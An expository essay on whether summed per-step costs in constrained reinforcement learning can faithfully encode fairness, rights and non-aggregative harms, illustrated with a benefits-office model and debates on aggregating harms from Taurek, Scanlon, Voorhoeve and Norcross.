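# Can Summed Per-Step Costs Express Fairness, Dignity and Rights?

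## What a cost signal is and which sums it takes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that measures success at the task. Designers often add a second number, the per-step cost, which is meant to measure the harm done at each step, and require the expected total of these costs to stay under a fixed limit. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

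Most uses involve physical requirements. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, mention an electric car that should not strand its passengers with an empty battery, and a robot that must limit its average risk of crossing unsafe ground. Researchers have also begun to put moral requirements into the same form. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, report that Wen and colleagues used CMDPs to express fairness constraints. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a wider trend of treating moral good and evil as further goals for a designer to write into a reward function. Whether this can work depends on what happens to a harm when it is counted as a cost and added to others.

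### A benefits office as a decision problem

A public office that handles benefit claims decides them one after another, and several governments have automated parts of this work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for review, but staff make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). South Africa automated more of the process for a grant for people with no income. The system checked bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases its decision was final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). One check looked for any bank deposit, so a temporary loan could count as income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The High Court declared some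 of the grant's regulations unconstitutional in January 2025, and the government appealed.

The office in our example is simpler than either of these, and it uses reinforcement learning. It handles one claim at each step. The *state* is everything the office has on record at that step, such as the details of the claim and the number of files already waiting for a caseworker. The *actions* are to pay the claim, refuse it, or pass it to a caseworker. Actions affect later states, since each claim passed on lengthens the queue. A *policy* is a rule that sets the office's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

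The model is *Markovian*, which means that rewards, costs and the probability of each next state depend only on the present state and action. Whether the office turned the same family away last month makes no difference to them unless the designer has recorded that in the state.

The reward might be one point for each claim settled, less the price of staff time. Designers usually *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. According to Nashed and colleagues, discounting balances present against future rewards and keeps the total finite when the process has no end.

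Suppose the designer defines the per-step cost as harm, measured in weeks that an eligible person goes without money. If a claim has a one-in-five chance of being valid, and a refused claimant must wait four weeks before she can apply again, then refusing the claim has a cost of 0.8 and paying it has a cost of 0.

### The constrained problem

Write r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in state s, and c₁, …, c_m for one or more per-step costs. A CMDP is then the problem of finding the policy π that solves

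$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expectation, the average over everything that chance might bring, each outcome weighted by its probability. The number d_i is the *budget* for cost i. The policies that keep every cost within its budget form the permitted set, which *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in such agents, writes as

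$$\Pi_C=\{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

Some authors leave the costs undiscounted, and some write the constraints as rewards that must stay above a floor, which is equivalent with the signs reversed.

There is a second way to write the expected total. Let x_π(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted as above, that policy π takes action a in state s. This table is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected total cost is each entry multiplied by the cost of that state and action, all added up:

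$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same table therefore have the same expected cost, whatever costs the designer chooses.

### The multiplier

Learning algorithms seldom attack the constrained problem directly. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, moves the budgets into the score and gives each cost a multiplier λ_i, which may not be negative:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J_r(\pi)-\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)\Big].$$

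With the multipliers fixed, this is an ordinary learning problem with a single reward at each step, r minus each λ_i times its cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. A multiplier tends to rise while its cost is over budget and to fall otherwise. If too many eligible people lose income, the penalty for a refusal grows until the policy refuses less often. At the solution, the multiplier is a *shadow price*, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. The relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the original when Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly under its budget. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this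 result.

A designer who knows the right multipliers cannot simply fix them and drop the budgets. Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why with an example that carries over to the office. Suppose that checking a claim by hand takes one unit of staff time, and that at least half of all claims must get a hand check. The policy that obeys the rule and uses the least staff time tosses a fair coin to decide whether to check each claim. To put the rule into a CMDP, give every unchecked claim a cost of 1 and set the budget at one half per claim. If the multiplier is below 1, checking no claims scores best, and if it is above 1, checking every claim does. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, including those that break the rule.

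So the multiplier has to keep changing during training, and its speed matters. In Szepesvári's simulation, a policy that adjusted faster than its multiplier kept swinging between the two extremes. An office trained this way would check everyone for a while and then no one. He adds that most papers with a two-speed method also adjust the policy faster than the multiplier. The example also shows that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose actions at random, though a problem with m budgets never requires this in more than m states.

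### The four sums

The expected total cost looks like one quantity. In a case that involves many people and several sorts of harm, it contains four separate additions. Let h_{p,k} be the amount of harm of kind k that a step does to person p, and w_k the weight that the designer gives to that kind. Then

$$J_c(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi}_{\text{chances}}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t}_{\text{time}}\;\underbrace{\sum_p}_{\text{people}}\;\underbrace{\sum_k w_k}_{\text{kinds}}\;h_{p,k}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

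The definition of a CMDP requires summing costs over possible outcomes and over time. Summing over people and kinds of harm is the designer's choice, and a designer could instead give each person, or each kind of harm, a separate cost and budget.

When costs are summed over time, harmless steps can make up for a harmful one. If the office has a budget of forty lost weeks over a thousand claims, it can decide 999 claims without fault, leave one eligible family without money for forty weeks, and stay within budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy may satisfy its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. It adds a limit on the cost of each action, recalculated as the budget runs down. Discounting also makes the total smaller when the same harm happens later.

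**People.** In a sum, a lighter burden on one person can make up for a heavier burden on another. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) formally models a choice of this kind. In each period, a caseworker gives one indivisible resource to one of two households. The official rule is to help the household that is worse off, but the caseworker may depart from it to raise total welfare. Suppose the poorer household has welfare of 2 and would gain 3, while the richer one has 6 and would gain 4. Following the official rule gives a total of 11. Helping the richer household gives 12, so it is the better choice by the sum, even though the poorer household stays at 2. The result also depends on who is included in the sum. Nashed and colleagues observe that most formal measures of fairness cover only the person the decision is about, and rarely that person's dependants.

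**Chances.** When costs are averaged over possible outcomes, low costs in most runs can offset very high costs in a few. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) imagine a policy that runs a hundred times with a budget of 25. Ninety runs cost nothing and ten cost 100 each. The average is 10, which is within budget, although one run in ten costs four times the limit. For the office, each run might be a month, and in the bad months a faulty data match might cut off a hundred families.

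The gap appears in trained agents too. When Tetteh and Fleming tested policies on a simulated navigation task, a standard algorithm called CPO averaged a cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. The other policies they tested on navigation exceeded the budget even on average. Jiang and colleagues list three other kinds of constraint: the agent never exceeds the limit, the probability of exceeding it stays small, or the expected size of the excess stays small.

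**Kinds of harm.** When different harms are added into one cost, less of one can make up for more of another. In the navigation tasks just mentioned, the cost at each step is the number of violations, whatever their type. The office might count lost weeks of income together with intrusive searches of bank accounts. If a search has a weight of 0.1 and a lost week a weight of 1, ten fewer searches offset one more lost week. Knoks and Slavkovik object to this in the case of rewards. In their view, moral reasons such as promises and harms come in different kinds, and one should expect them to be more than numbers "which can always be added up". Separate costs with separate budgets prevent the exchange in any policy that satisfies every budget, since fewer searches cannot then excuse lost weeks beyond their own limit. During training, though, the Lagrangian method combines all the costs into a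 single score again.

### Harms that may not be amounts

A harm is *non-aggregative* when its moral weight is not the sum of the harm done to each person or at each moment. A strict utilitarian, who holds that only total well-being matters, denies that such harms exist. People who believe in them have at least three kinds in mind.

Some concerns are about how losses are distributed. Suppose the office makes twelve mistakes a year, each of which costs a family a week's income. In one year twelve different families bear one mistake each, and in another a single family bears all twelve. The total loss is twelve weeks' income both times, but many people would call the second year worse, even assuming the twelfth week's loss hurts no more than the first.

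Others concern rights. Since 2022, Australian law has required a human decision-maker to consider a job seeker's circumstances before changing their income support. Between April 2022 and July 2024, an automated system cancelled 964 people's payments without this step, according to AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. If an official would have cancelled some of these payments anyway, those people lost no money because of the automation. But they still had a right to have a person consider their circumstances, and treating other claimants carefully does not make up for denying it.

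A relational harm lies in the relationship between people. For example, an official might have the power to stop any payment at will, with no one able to overrule him, but never use it. Every payment arrives on time, so a cost that counts lost weeks is zero at every step. The claimants are still at his mercy and have good reason to avoid displeasing him.

### Three standards for an encoding

A *faithful encoding* of a moral requirement is a set of costs and budgets that permits exactly the policies the requirement permits. Researchers who study what reward functions can express also use a weaker criterion and a stronger one.

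The weaker demand is only that the policy with the best score be the desired one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this is almost trivial to meet if the desired policy chooses actions without randomness and based only on the current state. For example, a designer can award a point whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes. But she must then already know the right action in every state, and the rewards add no information beyond that.

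A designer specifying the permitted set must also account for policies that are acceptable but not best. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls such a set a "set of acceptable policies" and distinguishes two versions. In the stricter version, all acceptable policies tie for the top score. In the looser one, their scores may differ as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. A budget resembles the looser version because it excludes the policies that exceed it and the reward ranks the rest. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, from good and bad, which do, and a permitted set is a matter of right and wrong.

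The stronger demand is that the numbers put all policies in the right order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate adopt this standard because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the order among the imperfect ones affects what the designer ends up with. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish between two failures, walking into the fire and standing still.

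An encoding can permit the right policies and still rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the office must never refuse anyone without giving a reason, and each unexplained refusal costs 1, with a budget of zero. This permits exactly the policies that meet the requirement. But a policy that refuses one family ten times without a reason has the same undiscounted cost as one that refuses ten families once each without a reason. If the first is worse, the ranking is wrong, and a training run that ends just short of compliance could stop at either.

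## What a summed cost can and cannot represent

As noted above, a policy's expected total cost depends only on its occupancy measure, the table of how often it takes each action in each state. To see why, start with a single step t. The expected cost at that step is the cost of each action in each state, multiplied by the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action. Discounting, adding over all steps and swapping the order of the two sums gives

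$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big]c(s,a).$$

The quantity in brackets is the table's entry for that state and action, x_π(s, a). The expected total cost is therefore *linear* in the table, as is the expected total reward. If every entry of one table lies halfway between the corresponding entries of two others, its expected total cost lies halfway between theirs.

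Each table can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. The tables that some policy can produce fill a solid with flat faces and no dents or holes. Its corners belong to deterministic policies, which never choose at random. Each budget cuts the solid along a flat plane and keeps only the points on one side. The points that remain after every cut form the permitted set, which also has no dents or holes because flat cuts cannot create them.

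### The mixture test

If a set of costs and budgets permits two policies π₁ and π₂, with tables x₁ and x₂, it also permits every policy whose table is a mixture of theirs. By linearity, the mixture αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ has cost αJ_c(π₁) + (1 − α)J_c(π₂), which cannot exceed the budget d if neither policy's cost does. A moral requirement that permits both policies but forbids one whose table is such a mixture therefore has no faithful encoding, however many costs the designer adds.

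The benefits office can produce a mixed table in two ways. It can toss a coin once, at the start, and follow one of the two policies from then on. Or it can make a new random choice in every state, taking action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári proves that this second method reproduces the table of any policy, even one that uses the whole history. The two methods therefore have equal expected costs, whatever the costs measure, even though what happens to the claimants can be quite different.

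### Treating two like applicants alike

Two people with identical claims apply to an office, one after the other, and the office can only approve or reject each claim. In this example, fairness requires the office to treat them alike, by either approving both claims or rejecting both. The office keeps no record of its first decision, so the state shows only which applicant it is dealing with.

Write c₁(A) and c₁(R) for the costs of approving and rejecting the first applicant, and c₂(A) and c₂(R) for the second, with any discount already included. Then

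$$C(AA)+C(RR)=c_1(A)+c_2(A)+c_1(R)+c_2(R),$$
$$C(AR)+C(RA)=c_1(A)+c_2(R)+c_1(R)+c_2(A).$$

The right-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the two totals are equal. If a budget d permits both fair pairs, the first total is at most 2d, but excluding both mixed pairs requires the second total to be more than 2d. No single cost can therefore permit both fair pairs and exclude both mixed ones. For the same reason, no single reward can score both fair pairs above both mixed ones.

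Two opposed costs do better. The first cost adds 1 for approving the first applicant and 1 for rejecting the second. The second cost adds 1 for rejecting the first applicant and 1 for approving the second. Each cost has a budget of 1.

| How the office decides | First cost | Second cost | Within both budgets | Same answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 1 | 1 | yes | always |
| Rejects both | 1 | 1 | yes | always |
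| Approves the first only | 2 | 0 | no | never |
| Approves the second only | 0 | 2 | no | never |
| Tosses a fair coin for each | 1 | 1 | yes | half the time |
| Tosses one fair coin for both | 1 | 1 | yes | always |

The budgets exclude both mixed pairs but permit tossing a separate coin for each applicant, so the applicants can still get different decisions half the time. Adding more costs would not help. The table for separate coins is an equal mixture of the tables for approving both and rejecting both, so any budgets that permit those two policies also permit separate coins. Tossing one coin for both applicants produces the same table, though it always treats them alike. To distinguish the two coin-tossing policies, a designer has to record the first decision in the state.

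So far the office has no reason to toss coins. But suppose it earns a point for each approval, and a third budget limits it to one approval on average. It then does best by approving each applicant with probability one half. Because it has no record of its first decision, it must toss separately for each applicant, so the best permitted policy is the unfair one.

The problem gets worse with more applicants. For ten applicants who are alike, ten costs are enough to rule out every unequal pattern of fixed decisions. Each cost keeps one applicant's chance of approval from exceeding the next applicant's, and the last keeps the tenth applicant's chance from exceeding the first's. But deciding each application by a separate fair coin flip also satisfies all ten budgets, and the chance that all ten applicants then get the same answer is only 1 in 512.

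### How many costs are enough

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the general rule for finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies. The *convex hull* of a list is the set of all mixtures of its tables. Several costs with budgets can separate the lists exactly when no unacceptable policy lies in the hull of the acceptable ones, and the number of costs needed never exceeds the number of unacceptable policies. One cost is enough exactly when the two hulls do not meet. For the two applicants, the hulls are line segments that cross in the middle, at the table for the separate coins.

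A deterministic policy is at a corner of the solid, so it is never a mixture of other points. Miura concludes that several costs can separate any list of deterministic policies from the other deterministic ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same table as an unacceptable one. If a designer could forbid randomness, two costs would therefore be enough to encode the like-applicants rule faithfully.

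There are good reasons to forbid randomisation. Szepesvári remarks that it is hard to justify to people in many applications because it raises questions of accountability and explanation, and few claimants would accept a coin toss as grounds for a rejection. But he also shows that forbidding it makes it harder to compute whether any policy meets the budgets. This check is a linear program, which computers can usually solve quickly, if the office may randomise, but otherwise it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He proves the check is NP-hard by turning the search for a route that visits every point on a map exactly once into a question about budgets.

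### Tasks that no single reward expresses

The two-line argument above adapts one by Abel and colleagues. In their example, which reverses the like-applicants rule, the agent must take different actions in two states. The office equivalent is a rule that exactly one of two qualified applicants must get the last grant. The same four numbers appear on both sides, so any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Changing the discount factor or how actions lead to new states does not change this.

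Abel and colleagues ask what rewards can express for three types of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is a partial ordering of policies, in which a designer ranks some as great, some as good and some as policies to avoid, and can leave the rest unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through. Such an ordering could express the instruction to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a halfway point within twenty. They prove that each type includes tasks no Markovian reward can express. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction, as long as it always goes in the same one.

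Requirements with an "or" in them cause a related problem. Suppose the office must give every rejected claimant a written reason or a chance to appeal, and decides on each separately. Three of the four combinations are acceptable. Charging 1 for each omission, with a budget of 1, excludes only the fourth, in which the claimant gets neither. A reward can rank all three acceptable policies above the fourth, but it cannot make the three tie for first place without the fourth tying as well. Abel and colleagues use this pattern to show that rewards can express more sets of acceptable policies when those policies only have to outrank the rest than when they must also tie for first. The budget no longer works if the office can choose at random. If it tosses one coin for the reason and another for the appeal, it omits one of the two on average and stays within budget, but a quarter of its rejected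 claimants get neither.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small problems, typically with four states and three actions, and testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not moral requirements, so we cannot infer from these shares how often rewards fail to express fairness rules. The trend is more worrying because a rule of equal treatment tends to permit policies that have little in common, such as approving everyone and rejecting everyone, and to forbid the policies between them. However, Abel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold in other problems.

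Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for any finite problem and any of the three types of task, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. For sets of acceptable policies, it checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. However, the designer has to supply the acceptable policies, and a fairness rule for a real caseload may permit more of them than anyone could list. The designer must also know the environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

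### Several rewards in one

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who already has several rewards and a rule for comparing policies by them. They show that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as the rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards. The result is related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the utilities of individuals.

Four rules that fail this test have obvious moral uses. A *lexical* rule compares policies by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties, as someone who puts rights before welfare might do. A *maximin* rule compares them by their lowest reward, which might be that of the worst-off claimant. A third rule counts how many rewards reach their thresholds. The fourth is the constrained rule, which requires one reward to reach a threshold and then maximises another.

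Maximin is the simplest example of why a weighted sum is not enough. Suppose one policy gives Ann ten weeks of income and Ben none, while a second gives Ben ten weeks and Ann none. Each scores 0 by maximin. An equal mixture of the two gives each person five weeks in expectation and scores 5. Under a single reward, a mixture's score is an average of the scores of its parts, so it cannot exceed both. In the trivial exception, Ann does no better than Ben under any policy, so the maximin score is always hers and her reward alone is enough.

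In a finite problem, giving the first reward a large enough weight in the sum picks out the same best policy as a lexical rule. Such a weight exists because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to separate. Ranking all policies, including randomised ones, is harder. A slight change in a randomised policy's probabilities can make its loss of the first reward as small as one likes, and for any fixed weight, some loss is small enough that a gain in the second reward outweighs it.

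A single reward cannot express the constrained rule unless the two rewards rank all policies alike, or the constraint has no effect because every policy reaches the threshold or none can exceed it. A CMDP can therefore express more than a single reward. With one cost per claimant and the same budget for each, it can limit the expected loss of whoever is worst off, which a single reward generally cannot do.

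Szepesvári illustrates the difference with two states, left and right, and two rewards. On the right, the agent can only stay, and it earns 1 of each reward. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which brings 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left with a probability β of more than one half, the best policy is to stay there with probability

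$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

This is one half when β is two thirds and three quarters when β is four fifths. In a problem with a single reward, some deterministic policy is best no matter where the agent starts. Here the agent has to randomise unless it always starts on the left, and the probability it should use depends on how often it starts there.

Suppose the left state represents difficult claims, and moving right represents handling one in a quick but harmful way. When difficult claims are rare, the good results in easy cases leave enough room in the budget for the office to handle every difficult claim harmfully. When they are common, the office has to be more careful. A woman with a difficult claim therefore has a chance of careful treatment that depends on who else applied that month, even though nothing about her own case has changed.

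### Whether one good policy is enough

Someone who prefers single rewards can reply that this asks too much. The office will follow only one policy, and Skalse and Abate showed that any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. If it is fair to approve both of the similar applicants, the designer only needs to award a point for each approval.

That reward does make the fair policy of approving both applicants best, with 2 points. But it gives 1 point for either mixed pair and 0 for rejecting both, so the other fair policy ranks below the two unfair ones. If training stops short of the best policy, the office may well end up with a mixed pair, which earns more reward than rejecting both.

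The designer also usually adds a moral requirement to some other aim, such as saving staff time, and has the algorithm find the best policy that meets it. With two applicants, she could solve the problem once with both approved and once with both rejected, then keep the better result, but with twenty pairs of like applicants she would have to solve it more than a million times.

### The reward hypothesis

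These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, a well-known claim in reinforcement learning due to Richard Sutton. It holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when this is true. The paper describes a goal as a preference between prospects, which are probability distributions over possible histories. A Markovian reward can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

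| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects compare as better, worse or equally good | Weighing justice against mercy, if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | Maximising reward within a budget for expected harm |
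| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Putting safety strictly before everything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may weaken or cancel a preference about what comes next, but not reverse it | Treating like applicants alike |

The last row covers the two applicants again. The office should prefer to approve the second if it approved the first, and to reject the second if it rejected the first, so the earlier decision reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues trace the example of Abel and colleagues to the same axiom. They also show that the other four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. A goal that breaks only the fifth axiom can thus be rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but expressing it requires a reward that takes earlier events into account.

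Budgets break the independence axiom. Suppose the office may cause at most ten lost weeks of income in expectation. Policy A earns 50 points and causes ten lost weeks, while policy B earns 80 and causes sixteen. A is better because B is over budget. Now mix each equally with a policy that earns 20 points and causes two lost weeks. The mixture with A earns 35 points and causes six lost weeks, while the mixture with B earns 50 and causes nine. Both are within budget, so the mixture with B is now better.

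Bowling and colleagues hold that constrained problems do not always fit their account of a goal, whereas Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem contains such constraints. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that some goals need constraints. In their example, an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit it can survive is solving a CMDP, and its best strategy may be to forage only half the time. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic solution that is at least as good as any other, so no such reward can represent the animal's goal.

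The reversal is a moral reason to distrust budgets on averages as well as single rewards. Policy B causes too much harm to be allowed on its own, but it becomes acceptable under such a budget if the office follows it only half the time. People who think a limit on harm applies to each claimant's treatment would not accept that result.

Anyone who wants strict priorities has to give up the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe one. The agent then has to compare policies by two numbers, the probability of staying safe and, where that is equal, the expected reward. In the paper's example, the agent gives up a high reward on one side of a small map because the other side is safer, but goes for the higher reward where both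 sides are equally safe. Optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties that they have with a single reward and lose in CMDPs. The drawback is that even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any amount of reward. If the unsafe outcome were wrongful rejection, the office would keep checking a claim as long as each check made wrongful rejection any less likely.

Completeness raises a different problem, which adding more costs of the same kind does not solve. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critique of the field's basic assumptions, argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values. Separate budgets for two harms avoid an exchange rate between them, but the designer must still choose the budgets, and the reward still ranks every pair of policies within them.

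### What the numbers mean

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences, whose form is distinct from their meaning. In their view, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Its meaning depends on the preference between policies that the whole reward function produces, and many different functions produce the same preference. The comparison also applies to costs, since doubling every cost together with its budget leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged. A designer may measure harm carefully in weeks of lost income, but she has to look at which policies her encoding permits to find out what it requires of the office.

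Abel and Ho expect that there are many other ways to connect rewards with preferences, and that researchers have explored only a few. Some formalisms already go beyond sums. A *reward machine* gives rewards that depend on a small record of past events, and *linear temporal logic* specifies what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares seventeen formalisms and finds that reward machines, linear temporal logic, rewards averaged over the long run and two further alternatives can each express some task that the other four cannot.

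## Many small harms against one large harm

Suppose a designer gives a headache a cost of 1 and a death a cost of 1,000,000, and an agent can prevent either one death or N headaches. If it prevents the headaches, the total cost is 1,000,000. If it prevents the death, the total cost is N. So 1,000,001 headaches outweigh the death. Raising the cost of a death only increases the number of headaches needed to outweigh it. For any positive headache cost h and any finite death cost D, the headaches outweigh the death whenever N is greater than D/h.

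A budget on this cost does not help. A limit of 1,000,000 permits a policy that lets one person die and forbids one that leaves 1,000,001 people with headaches. The multiplier does not help either, because it scales both harms by the same factor. Discounting does change the answer, but for no moral reason. With γ = 0.99, one headache at every step forever has a total cost of 100, so headaches that come one at a time never outweigh a death today. A death 1,375 steps from now counts for slightly less than a headache today.

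### Taurek's case against counting

Many people think that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death. One way to defend this is to deny that losses to different people add up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines six people who will die without a drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think the owner of the drug ought to save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

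Taurek's argument starts from a case in which David owns the drug and does nothing wrong by taking it himself. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because their value to him adds up. But a person's loss matters to Taurek because of what it means to that person. He warns against reacting to fifty people in pain as if one person had a pain fifty times as intense.

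Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that this reasoning has implications beyond Taurek's main conclusion. Taurek thinks a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a third party's duties cannot differ from that man's. It follows that the third party has no duty to save the life rather than the arm. Taurek accepts this, but most people would not. They can say that the man may favour his arm because it is his, and that a third party does not have that reason.

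Taurek treats public resources differently. If a volcano threatens an island, a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail to the larger group, because the citizens would have agreed to that rule in advance. The rule gives each of them the best chance of rescue as long as nobody knows where they will be. The argument fails for people who already know that they live at the sparsely populated end. A benefits office is in the captain's position. Its claimants might all accept a rule that minimizes total lost weeks if none of them knew whose claim would be difficult, but someone with an unusual work history already knows that theirs will be.

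### Claims close enough to compare

Refusing ever to add harms together can also mean saving one person from death while leaving a billion others to become paralysed, which Tomlin (2017) finds implausible in *On Limited Aggregation*. Many philosophers therefore want to add some harms and not others.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching. But he also thinks the number of people harmed matters when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

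Frances Kamm holds a similar view. If an agent can save only one of two people from death, she thinks the chance to cure a third person's sore throat along with one of them should not decide the matter. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the help would benefit her and the worse off she would be without it.
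2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. The agent adds up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and satisfies the larger sum.

Under this procedure, saving enough people from being permanently bedridden outweighs saving one person from death, but sparing people a very minor harm never does, no matter how many they are. Mann (2026) defends this position, the Relevance View, as a middle ground between adding up all harms and adding up none.

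Supporters of limited aggregation explain in different ways why small harms are irrelevant when weighed against a much larger one. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, appeals to sympathy. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, reports another explanation, that nobody is permitted to prefer keeping her own finger to saving a stranger's life. On this view, if each of a thousand people ought to give up her finger, they have no stronger case together than each has alone.

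### The case for adding

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues in small steps that enough headaches are worse than a death. He claims that enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some mutilation that would be worse than a death if enough people suffered it. If "worse than" is transitive, it follows that enough headaches are worse than a death. With six steps at ten to one each, a million headaches equal one death, as in the cost table above.

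Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or give up transitivity. Rejecting the top step means believing that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The philosopher Larry Temkin uses a similar spectrum, devised by Stuart Rachels, to argue against transitivity. Norcross illustrates what giving it up would mean with a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Without transitivity, each option can be worse than one of the others, so the driver has no best choice.

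A second argument needs only three outcomes. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, thinks ordinary intuition supports two judgements:

- One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death.
- Five million people each running that risk is better than all of them having a moderate headache for a day.

By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches. Anyone who accepts both judgements and still thinks a death is worse than any number of headaches has a circular ranking.

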